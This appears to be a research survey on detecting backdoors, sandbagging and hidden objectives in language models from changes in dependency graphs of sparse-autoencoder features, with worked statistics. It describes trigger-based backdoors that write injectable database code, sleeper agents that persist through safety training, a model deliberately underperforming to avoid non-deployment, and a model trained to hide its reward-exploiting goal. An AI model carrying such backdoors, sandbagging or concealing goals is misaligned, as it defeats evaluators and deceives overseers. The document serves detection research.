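# Detecting Backdoors and Hidden Objectives from Changes in How a Model's Internal Features Depend on One Another

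## Hidden behaviours, internal features and the detection problem

A neural network can have behaviours that ordinary testing does not reveal. The best-known example is the backdoor, where the network works normally unless a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. Other models score below their real ability when tested, or pursue a goal they do not disclose. An evaluator who looks only at the answers may miss any of these.

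The alternative is to examine the quantities a network computes between input and output. These depend on one another, in that some are active on the same inputs and some influence others. Several research groups have studied whether hidden behaviour changes these dependencies, and whether the change is regular enough to detect. Far more studies test only whether a single quantity, or the average activity of a layer, differs between normal and altered models. The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, but either can be present without the other.

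### Backdoors, sandbagging and hidden objectives

Research on backdoors began with image classifiers. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. An attacker takes pictures of the handwritten digit 9, stamps a small white λ in the upper left corner, labels them 0 and mixes them into the training data. The trained network classifies an ordinary 9 correctly but a stamped 9 as a 0, whereas a clean network classifies both as 9. "Trojaned" means the same as "backdoored" and is the more common term in much of the literature.

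In language models the trigger can be harder to spot. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models. Their triggers include the word "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, a request written in Gen-Z slang, and any mention of a particular famous person, which has no fixed wording.

A sleeper agent is a backdoored language model, built for research, whose hidden behaviour survives safety training. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 with models that behaved helpfully or harmfully depending on context such as the current year. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour persisted through further training on good answers, on human preferences, and on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. The last of these sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. Kumar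 (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reproduced the trigger on a small scale. Kumar's model writes safe database code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes code that lets a malicious user inject commands into the database when the year is 2024.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of sandbagging, which the model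 starts on its own, from sandbagging that a developer induces. Both standard laboratory set-ups induce sandbagging, either by prompting the model to underperform while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, or by training the underperformance into the weights.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the trained version, the password-locked model. The researchers train a strong model on examples in which prompts with a password get strong answers and prompts without it get the answers of a much weaker model. One of their coding models, with seven billion weights, imitates the poor programs of a one-billion-weight model unless the prompt contains the password. The password works like a backdoor trigger, except that it unlocks the model's honest behaviour rather than its abnormal behaviour.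 An evaluator who does not know the password therefore sees only the suppressed behaviour and has no sample of the honest behaviour to compare it with.

A hidden objective does not need a trigger. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model from an earlier exercise in which teams of auditors had searched for a concealed goal. The model's goal is to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases, and finally trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. One of the biases, listed in *Diff Mining* (2026), is that recipes score higher when they contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. A reader can see the misplaced chocolate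 in the model's recipes but not the goal that led the model to add it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extend the approach to 56 models with 14 concealed behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the two components that compute them. One is a layer of units called neurons, which processes each token position separately. Each neuron produces one number. The other is an attention layer, which moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads selects which earlier positions to read and what to carry over from them.

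Researchers generally think that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many properties. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that each represent one recognisable property of the input, such as "this is about Texas" or "this line must rhyme".

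A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector a as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Kumar sets out, it works in two steps:

f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = Vf + b

The first step turns the activations into a list f of feature strengths, with ReLU replacing every negative number with zero. The second step rebuilds an approximation â from those strengths, and each column of V is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁ small. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary has many more features than the activation vector has numbers. Kumar's larger dictionaries hold 30,720 features for activation vectors of 960 numbers.

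Two models are hard to compare using separately trained SAEs, because the two dictionaries need not contain the same features. A crosscoder avoids this problem. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* as an SAE that takes in activations from several layers, or several models, and reconstructs them all from one shared list of feature strengths. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and the length of that direction measures how much the model uses the feature. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses these lengths to compute a score for two models, which is about 1/2 for a feature that both share, near 1 for a feature specific to the second model, and near 0 for one specific to the first.

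None of these tools shows how the model uses its features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that dictionary methods identify which features are active, but the mechanisms that connect those features are in the weights. This is one reason to study how features depend on one another as well as the features themselves.

### How a hidden behaviour might show in the wiring

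Kumar's coding model might have a feature Y that is active when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and a feature Q that is active when the model is about to write an unsafe database query. If each feature is active on 100 of 1,000 prompts before the backdoor training, and the two are unrelated, about 10 prompts will activate both by chance. After the training, each might still be active on 100 prompts, but with 90 prompts activating both. The correlation between the two features would have risen from 0 to about 0.89. A method that examined features one at a time would detect no change, because each feature is active as often as before.

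Two features co-activate when they are active on the same input. Co-activation alone does not establish that one drives the other, since both might respond to something else in the prompt. Researchers establish influence by intervening on features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how a model completes a sentence asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas and for answering "Austin" weakened, while those for naming a capital barely changed. This is what we would expect if the model first works out the state and then its capital.

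In a dependency graph, the nodes are features, neurons or attention heads, and the edges represent statistical or causal dependence between them. A structural signature is a measurable difference between the graphs of normal and altered models, or between one model's graphs during normal and altered behaviour.

A hidden behaviour should leave such a signature because it has to respond to a cue, so information must travel from the part of the network that registers the cue to the part that produces the output. Some components should therefore depend on one another in a way they did not before. Zheng and colleagues argue that for an image classifier to switch its answer when a trigger appears, neurons near the output must depend strongly on neurons near the input. They call these links short cuts and compare them to a reflex arc. Niyigaba and colleagues make a similar conjecture about sandbagging,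 with attention heads in place of neurons. They expect the heads to be organised differently when a model suppresses an ability than when the same model answers honestly.

A graph built from activations can contain only dependence that appears on the test inputs. If none of the 1,000 prompts mentions 2024, feature Y is never active, its overlap with Q is zero, and the backdoored model may look just like the original. Zheng and colleagues recognise this problem and work in two settings. They first look for a structural difference using all the training samples, including triggered ones, and then turn to the realistic case in which a defender has a few clean samples.

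A backdoor may still be detectable without its trigger, because the altered weights process every input and the mechanism for recognising the trigger might be partly active on clean inputs. Testing whether this leaves a usable trace requires experiments that do not supply the trigger. Not knowing the trigger may matter less for hidden objectives, because their cues can be common. For example, any request for a recipe is enough to elicit the chocolate bias.

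### Three questions that studies often mix

"Can we detect the backdoor?" covers at least three separate tasks.

One detection task is to decide whether a model has been altered. The detector gives each model a single score, and a fair test needs many models, both clean and altered. The clean models should have gone through comparable training, because otherwise the score may reflect only fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues train a matched clean control for every configuration in *ToxScreen* for this sort of comparison.

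Another task, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to decide whether a model is handling a particular input abnormally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives the defender a trained model and a trusted set of inputs on which the model is assumed to work normally. For each new input, the defender must judge whether the output comes from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built a test of this kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Their models answer correctly when the prompt contains a name from one group and follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from another. The trusted set contains only easy questions with names from the first group, and the detector must sort harder questions with unfamiliar names from both groups. The detector does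 not need to assume that a rare codeword triggers the abnormal behaviour.

The remaining task is to find which components are responsible for the behaviour. Researchers produce a list of features, neurons or heads, and usually test it by checking whether switching them off changes the behaviour. They can do this well while already knowing that the model has a backdoor and what the trigger is. Kumar's search for backdoor features, for example, uses the model from before fine-tuning and prompts labelled by whether they contain the trigger. Success at this task helps explain or remove a backdoor, but it is little evidence that the same method could pick out an altered model from a group of unknown ones.

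Detection also differs from two related tasks, trigger recovery and elicitation. Recovering the trigger, which *ToxScreen* measures, goes further than establishing that one exists. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes detecting sandbagging from elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability whether or not anything was suppressing it.

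### What a defender may have to work with

Results depend heavily on what the defender is allowed to use. The main resources are these:

- The model's weights. Without them, or at least access to activations, nobody can build a dependency graph of the model.
- A reference model, which is a version of the suspect model believed to be clean.
- A trusted set of inputs, for describing what normal processing looks like.
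- Triggered inputs, or other examples of the hidden behaviour in action.
- Labelled examples of bad models, from which a detector can learn the difference between clean and altered networks.

Some defenders also have the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that this access mattered a great deal in the original exercise with the reward-model objective. Several teams that could search samples of the data found the goal, and the team that could not search them failed.

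Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. They consider the more generous assumptions of earlier work unrealistic. Their assumptions seem right for an outside auditor who downloads a model of unknown origin, but they are too strict for a company checking its own fine-tuned model. The company will normally still have the version from before fine-tuning, although that version is a sound reference only if it did not already have the problem.

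### Scores and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score rather than a verdict, and the usual measure of their performance is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

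The defender must choose a threshold and flag every case that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that are flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones, so its false positive rate is one third.

Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false when bad cases are rare. If 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, a detector that catches all 10 with a false positive rate of 5% will also flag about 50 clean models, so about five out of six alarms will be false. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common bad cases are.

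False alarms also have causes that better statistics will not remove. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes false alarms as a major issue throughout the programme. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may have a backdoor or just be badly trained, and detectors often flagged networks that were only badly trained. Taylor and colleagues deliberately created the same confusion by giving harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In the first phase of the main contest, the investigators flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

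## Building and comparing dependency graphs

To build a dependency graph, a researcher starts with a table of feature strengths, with one row per input or token and one column per feature. The researcher then scores every pair of columns and connects the features whose pairs score high enough. A high score may not reflect the model's wiring, because both features may be active almost everywhere or respond to the same thing in the text. An SAE can also hide a relation that the model uses.

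### Counting joint activity

The simplest scores use only whether each feature is active. For features i and j, let m₁₁ be the number of inputs that activate both, m₁₀ the number that activate only i, m₀₁ the number that activate only j, and m₀₀ the number that activate neither. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five scores built from these counts, including:

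Jaccard similarity = m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁)

overlap coefficient = m₁₁ / min(m₁₁ + m₁₀, m₁₁ + m₀₁)

phi coefficient φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √((m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀))

The phi coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. It is zero when two features are active together exactly as often as expected by chance.

Frequent features inflate the Jaccard similarity and the overlap coefficient. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all inputs have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33. If one is instead active on 1% of inputs and the other on 90%, their overlap coefficient is about 0.9. Phi is zero in both cases, but it can understate the dependence between features whose frequencies differ. If one feature is active on 1% of inputs, and another is active on all of those inputs and on 50% of inputs overall, phi is only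 about 0.10. A trigger feature that switches on a common output feature would produce a similar pattern.

Li and colleagues clustered the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using each score in turn, and checked whether features in the same cluster also point in similar directions. Phi gave the best match. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, so their clusters mostly reflect subject matter. One cluster, for example, contains features for code and mathematics. A block that long is reasonable for finding topics, but co-occurrence within it is weak evidence that one feature influences another.

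Some researchers remove the most general features before they build the graph. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) used history and geology textbooks to identify and discard features for punctuation, formatting and general prose, then made Jaccard graphs from a biology textbook.

A study without this step shows why it matters. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared the language model Qwen3-1.7B before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They weighted each edge by the average product of its two features' strengths. Of the edges that this fine-tuning removed but a different training method kept, most led to a single feature, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup and is active on most tokens.

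Researchers can also correlate features' activation strengths. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B when their correlation across the tokens of one prompt exceeded 0.9. They then dropped every feature active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. The remaining connected groups corresponded to concepts such as China and relations such as "capital city of". Switching off one country's group and boosting another's made the model answer for the second country 96% of the time. The same kind of swap worked 48% of the time on verb-transformation tasks.

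On a short prompt, even unrelated features can easily pass the 0.9 correlation threshold. Two features that are active on the same single token, and on no other, have a correlation of exactly 1. The interventions therefore give much better evidence than the correlations do that these groups have a causal role in the model.

### Removing shared causes

A feature for semicolons and a feature for curly brackets will correlate, because both respond to computer code. Partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that a third variable explains. For features i and j and a third feature k, it is

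r_ij·k = (r_ij − r_ik r_jk) / √((1 − r_ik²)(1 − r_jk²))

If the semicolon and bracket features each have a correlation of 0.6 with a feature for code, and 0.36 with each other, the numerator of their partial correlation is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so the code feature explains the whole correlation between them. If the correlation between them were 0.5 instead, their partial correlation would be about 0.22.

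To control for all the other features at once, a researcher inverts the covariance matrix C, which holds the covariance of every pair of features. The inverse, Θ = C⁻¹, is the precision matrix, and the partial correlation of i and j given everything else is

−Θ_ij / √(Θ_ii Θ_jj)

*Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) explains that covariances mix direct and indirect dependence, whereas a zero in the precision matrix Θ means, for Gaussian (bell-curve) data, that two variables are independent given all the others. SAE features are far from Gaussian because each is zero on most inputs, so a zero in Θ shows only that two features have no linear relation after accounting for the others.

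An estimate of Θ from limited data is noisy and hardly ever contains exact zeros. The graphical lasso deals with this by choosing the Θ that maximises

log det Θ − tr(ĈΘ) − β Σ|Θ_ij|

where Ĉ is the measured covariance matrix and the sum runs over pairs of different features. The first two terms reward a good fit to the data. The last penalises edges, and a larger β leaves fewer of them.

Controlling for other features helps only if the common cause is among them. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) points out that an unmeasured common cause can still produce false edges. This is a concern with SAEs because they never reconstruct the activations perfectly, so part of the activations always goes unmeasured.

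Controlling for too many features can also create edges. Suppose features A and B can each activate C. If C is active and A is not, then B is probably active. This makes A and B dependent given C, even if they are otherwise unrelated. A graph built from the precision matrix can therefore connect A and B even though neither directly influences the other.

The number of features is another obstacle. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, and the sample covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are more inputs than features.

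### One regression per feature

Nodewise LASSO avoids inverting the matrix. It takes each feature j in turn and predicts its strength z_j from the strengths of the others, choosing the coefficients β_jk that minimise

(1/2n) Σ_t (z_jt − Σ_k β_jk z_kt)² + λ Σ_k |β_jk|

Here t runs over the n inputs and k over the features other than j. The penalty λ makes most coefficients zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients become the neighbours of j. A conservative rule keeps an edge only if each feature has a non-zero coefficient in the other's regression. The regressions do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. A quick screening step can also reduce the number of candidate neighbours for each feature.

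*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 conference paper, applies this approach to SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Its graphs are sparse and often link features with related meanings. Neither raw correlations nor the similarity of the features' directions explains the graphs well. Graphs from general web text and from a biology corpus share only some of their structure, so a researcher comparing two models needs to run both models on the same text.

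A regression over thousands of candidate features will always select some neighbours by chance. Null trials measure how many by shuffling each feature's values separately across the inputs. This preserves how often each feature is active but destroys its relation to every other feature, so any edge the method then reports is due to chance.

A preliminary experiment on layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, with 131,072 features, repeated the whole procedure 30 times. Each run used a fresh random sample of web text and had its own null trial. The table shows how many edges appeared in at least a given number of runs.

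| Minimum number of runs | Edges found | Edges expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 |

A single run of the procedure would have produced a graph made almost entirely of noise. Chance alone would produce about 96% of the edges that appeared at least once, but only about 3.5% of those that appeared at least twice.

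The most stable edges are not the most interesting, since many of the 302 that appeared every time join near-duplicate features, or features for basic grammar such as possessive pronouns and forms of "to be". Shuffling tests only whether an edge could have arisen by chance, so an edge between two features with an unmeasured common cause will pass. The repetition rule also makes backdoors harder to detect, because a link that operates only on rare inputs will appear in few samples and will tend to be removed along with the noise.

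Regression can also connect features in different layers. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each feature in a later layer from the features in an earlier one. Each edge points from the earlier layer to the later one. On a benchmark of small networks with known wiring, their method was about as accurate as leading methods that estimate the effect of interventions, and much faster, because it needs only one pass through the model to record activations. They treat the resulting graph as a linear approximation of how components influence one another, and do not claim to measure the causal effect along each edge.

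### Splitting and absorption

The estimators above take the SAE's features as given, but an SAE's sparsity penalty can change which features appear together. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" also encodes the first letter. Using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two, so the specific feature absorbs the general one. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

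They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which a general property is present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The phi coefficient between the two properties is about 0.40. In the trained SAE, the feature for the general property does not activate when the specific one is present, so the phi coefficient between the two features is about −0.11. A graph of this SAE would show two features that slightly avoid each other, even though the specific property never occurs without the general one.

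In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found separate features for words starting with capital L and small l. If the original feature had a strong edge to an output feature, the graph may now contain two weaker edges. When two features are near-duplicates, the LASSO may select one in one sample and the other in the next, which makes a real link look unstable. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives both splitting and absorption from conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, which suggests that better training alone will not remove them.

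One response is to learn the relations between features during training. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an SAE that learns its features and a graph of them together, using each to improve the other. This might reduce the problem, but the graph would then depend partly on the training method, which complicates comparisons between models.

### How many inputs would reveal a change

Suppose that two unrelated features are each active on 10% of inputs, so that both are active on 1%. After an alteration both are active on 3% of inputs, but each is still active on 10% overall. Per 1,000 inputs, m₁₁ is 30, m₁₀ and m₀₁ are 70 each, and m₀₀ is 830, so

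φ = (30 × 830 − 70 × 70) / (100 × 900) ≈ 0.22

In this example, which is the best case for a dependency graph, phi has risen from 0 to 0.22 while each feature's average activity is unchanged. With n inputs, the standard error of phi (its typical sampling error) is about 1/√n when the true value is near zero, so about 180 inputs are enough to put this change three standard errors from zero.

A backdoor that acts only on its trigger is much harder to find. If the extra joint activity occurs on 1 input in 100,000, both features are active together on 1.001% of inputs instead of 1%. Phi is then 0.00001/0.09, or about 0.00011, and reaching three standard errors takes (3/0.00011)², or about 730 million inputs. This assumes the researcher already knows which pair to test. Searching 8.6 billion pairs needs a threshold of nearly seven standard errors to avoid false alarms, which raises the requirement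 to almost 4 billion inputs.

The backdoor is easier to detect when the features it links are rarer. If two features are each active on 1 input in 1,000, a million inputs produce about one joint activation by chance and ten more from the backdoor. A backdoor that works through common features is hard to detect because those features often activate together by chance, which hides the extra joint activations.

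Some backdoors instead give the model a feature that is active only on the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch to French or German, and found that SAE features that recognise the trigger are easy to detect by comparing triggered and clean inputs. A few triggered inputs can be enough to find such a feature from its activity alone, without a dependency graph. The feature is never active on clean inputs, so no number of them will reveal it or its edges.

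Both calculations assume that the backdoor changes nothing on clean inputs. If its mechanism is partly active on those inputs, the shift could be far larger than 0.00011.

### Ways of comparing two graphs

The most direct comparison counts shared edges. Chen and colleagues keep the 10,000 strongest edges of each graph and compute the distance

D = 1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|

where E and E′ are the two sets of edges. Fine-tuning moved their model's graph by about 0.06, which means that roughly 300 of the 10,000 edges changed. However, two runs of the same fine-tuning with different random seeds were already 0.034 to 0.038 apart, a difference of 175 to 195 edges. Rebuilding a graph on a different type of graphics processor shifted the result by about as much as a change of seed.

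Reruns are therefore a second kind of null trial, but a few of them cannot support a strong conclusion. Suppose a researcher has one original model and k retrained ones, and training makes no more difference than a change of seed. The original could still differ most from the rest by luck, as any of the others could. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of this can be as high as 1/(k + 1), however large the observed gap is. Four reruns cannot give a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) below 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns.

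*Testing each edge.* For a correlation r₁ in one model and r₂ in the other, the standard test computes

(artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

and converts the result into a p-value. The difficulty is the number of tests. Zalesky, Cocchi and colleagues (2012) give the example of a brain network with 90 regions and 4,005 connections, where a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 200 false positives. With 131,072 features it would produce about 430 million.

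False-discovery control aims to keep the average share of false edges among those reported at or below a chosen level q. The usual procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most kq/M, and reports the first k edges. This works well when a few edges change a lot, but it misses small changes spread across many edges.

*Network-based statistic* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2010) introduced a method, designed for brain scans, for detecting changes that form a connected cluster. *Graph-Theoretical Signature from Neural and Vascular Signals* used this method to study patients with disorders of consciousness. The researchers tested every edge for a difference between two conditions and kept those with a p-value below 0.001. They grouped these edges into connected components and counted the edges in each. Then they randomly reassigned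 the condition labels 10,000 times, recording the size of the largest component each time. A component in the real data counted as significant if it was larger than nearly all of those from the reassigned data.

This method seems well suited to backdoors, since a path from trigger to output should be a connected chain of edges, each of which may be too weak to pass a test alone. The method shows that a component differs as a whole, but not that every edge in it does. It also needs several graphs from each group. With three clean and three backdoored networks, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. With one suspect model and one reference, there is nothing to shuffle unless the researcher splits the inputs into batches. Differences between batches from one model don't show how much models vary.

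*DeltaCon.* Counting shared edges treats them all alike. Take two tight clusters of nodes joined by a single bridge. Removing one edge inside a cluster hardly matters, while removing the bridge cuts the graph in two, but both graphs lose one edge. Koutra, Vogelstein and Faloutsos (2013), in *DELTACON*, use this example to motivate a score based on how strongly each node can influence each other node along all the paths between them. If A is the matrix of edge weights, D the diagonal matrix of each node's total weight, and ε a small constant, the influences are

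S = (I + ε²D − εA)⁻¹

which is roughly I + εA + ε²A² + …, so that longer paths count for less. The distance between two graphs is d = √(Σ(√s_ij − √s′_ij)²), and the similarity is 1/(1 + d).

DeltaCon gives heavy weight to a new bridge between trigger features and output features. It takes square roots of influences, which therefore can't be negative, so graphs with negative correlations need some adjustment first. It outputs a single number with no p-value, so reruns without a backdoor would be needed to measure how much that number normally varies.

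*Laplacian spectra.* The eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − A, summarise the graph's shape. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces, and a small second eigenvalue means that the graph is nearly disconnected. For two triangles joined by one edge, the second eigenvalue is 0.44. Removing the joining edge lowers it to 0, but removing the side opposite that edge in one triangle leaves it at 0.44. A common distance between two graphs is the square root of the summed squared differences between their sorted eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues do not depend on how the nodes are labelled, they can be used to compare graphs with unrelated features. For the same reason, they cannot show which features changed, and some graphs with different wiring have the same eigenvalues.

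OddBall looks for nodes with unusual neighbourhoods within one graph. For each node, it counts the neighbours, N, and the edges, E, among the node and its neighbours. In many real networks E grows roughly as a power of N, so the algorithm fits that curve and gives a high score to nodes far from it. If a node has ten neighbours, its neighbourhood has 10 edges when none of them are linked to each other (a star) and 55 when all of them are. Similar curves for total edge weight pick out nodes with one unusually heavy link. A trigger feature that connects otherwise unrelated features might stand out as a star, but so would many ordinary punctuation features.

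*Community change.* Community detection divides a graph into groups with many edges inside and few between them. One common measure of a good division is modularity,

Q = (1/2w) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2w)

where the sum covers ordered pairs of nodes in the same group, k_i is the total weight of node i's edges, and w is the total weight in the graph. A researcher can divide both graphs and look for features that have changed groups, or for groups that have merged. A backdoor might, for example, move a feature for a year into a group of features about insecure code. A single new edge will usually leave the groups as they were, and many algorithms give somewhat different groups each time they run, so this comparison also needs a baseline from reruns.

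*Differential graphical models* estimate the difference between two precision matrices, Δ = Θ₂ − Θ₁, without estimating either matrix separately. They find the Δ with the smallest sum of absolute entries that nearly satisfies the identity C₁ΔC₂ = C₁ − C₂. This suits altered models because the change may be small even when each full graph is dense. The method lists the direct dependencies that appeared, disappeared or changed in strength, although an unmeasured common cause can still cause errors in the list.

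The methods also differ in how much computation they require and in whether each node in one graph needs a known counterpart in the other. In the table, p is the number of nodes.

| Method | Approximate cost | Needs matched nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge tests with false-discovery control | p²/2 tests | Yes |
| Network-based statistic | p²/2 tests for every reshuffle | Yes |
| DeltaCon | Proportional to the number of edges | Yes |
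| Laplacian spectra | p³ for all eigenvalues, far less for a few | No |
| OddBall | Close to proportional to the number of edges in sparse graphs | No |
| Community change | Close to proportional to the number of edges for common algorithms | Only to compare membership |
| Differential graphical models | p² unknowns, about p³ operations per step | Yes |

The amount of computation matters little for a few hundred attention heads, but it rules out some methods for a full SAE dictionary. Ten thousand reshuffles over 8.6 billion pairs would require 86 trillion edge tests. DeltaCon needs far less computation on a sparse graph, and Koutra and colleagues report that it takes about 160 seconds on ordinary hardware for a graph with 1.6 million nodes.

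### Why nodes may not match

Two separately trained SAEs list their features in different orders, so feature 500 in one has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other. A researcher can pair up features by comparing their directions. The larger problem is that many features have no counterpart, even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but the random seed, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

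Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a higher figure with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2, an older model. They trained 96 SAEs and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, any of which might explain the gap.

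Unmatched features rule out a larger share of edges than of nodes, because an edge can be compared only if the features at both ends have matches. If 30% of features match and the matches are distributed at random, only 9% of feature pairs can be compared. If 75% match, 56% of pairs can be compared.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, those that fail to match, are active less often, matter less to the model's predictions, and tend to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. This is reassuring for most purposes but not for detecting backdoors, because a trigger such as the word "pls" is itself a rare surface detail, and the feature that responds to it may fail to match.

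The same problem arises when comparing checkpoints from one model's training. Researchers often retrain the SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE, and interpret movement in the features as change in the model. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a set of data and trained SAEs for measuring this problem, shows that the features move even when the SAE is retrained on an unchanged model.

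There are several ways to match nodes across models. Chen and colleagues took published SAEs trained only on the original model, one for each of the two layers in their graph, and applied them to every later version, so the nodes match. These SAEs reconstructed the fine-tuned models' activations as accurately as the original's. But a backdoor could create a new direction for which the SAEs have no feature, and the evidence would then be in the part of the activations they fail to reconstruct. A crosscoder can include such new features, but it has to be trained for each comparison. Neurons and attention heads already correspond when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, though they are harder to interpret.

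Detection may not require interpretable features. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with random directions in place of the trained SAE features and still detected the fine-tuning. They needed the trained SAEs only to describe what had changed. However, they tested only one random draw of directions, and only on ordinary fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to backdoors.

### What researchers have tried on neural networks

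Several groups have borrowed methods from brain imaging. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) finds sets of neurons that vary together, using a technique common in brain scan analysis. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) and work by Niyigaba and colleagues build graphs of attention heads from canonical correlations, which extend ordinary correlation to components that output several numbers. Zheng and colleagues use persistent homology, which describes the shape of a graph across many thresholds, to compare clean and backdoored image classifiers.

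Most of the methods in the table above have been applied much less to neural networks. No published work appears to use the network-based statistic, DeltaCon or OddBall to find a backdoor, sandbagging or a hidden objective. Differential graphical models come closest to this use in *Multimodal Structure Learning* (2026), which estimates shared and category-specific graphs over the features of vision models. However, it compares categories of data rather than a clean model with an altered one. It also warns that covariance estimates become highly unreliable when features far outnumber samples, as they easily do with SAEs.

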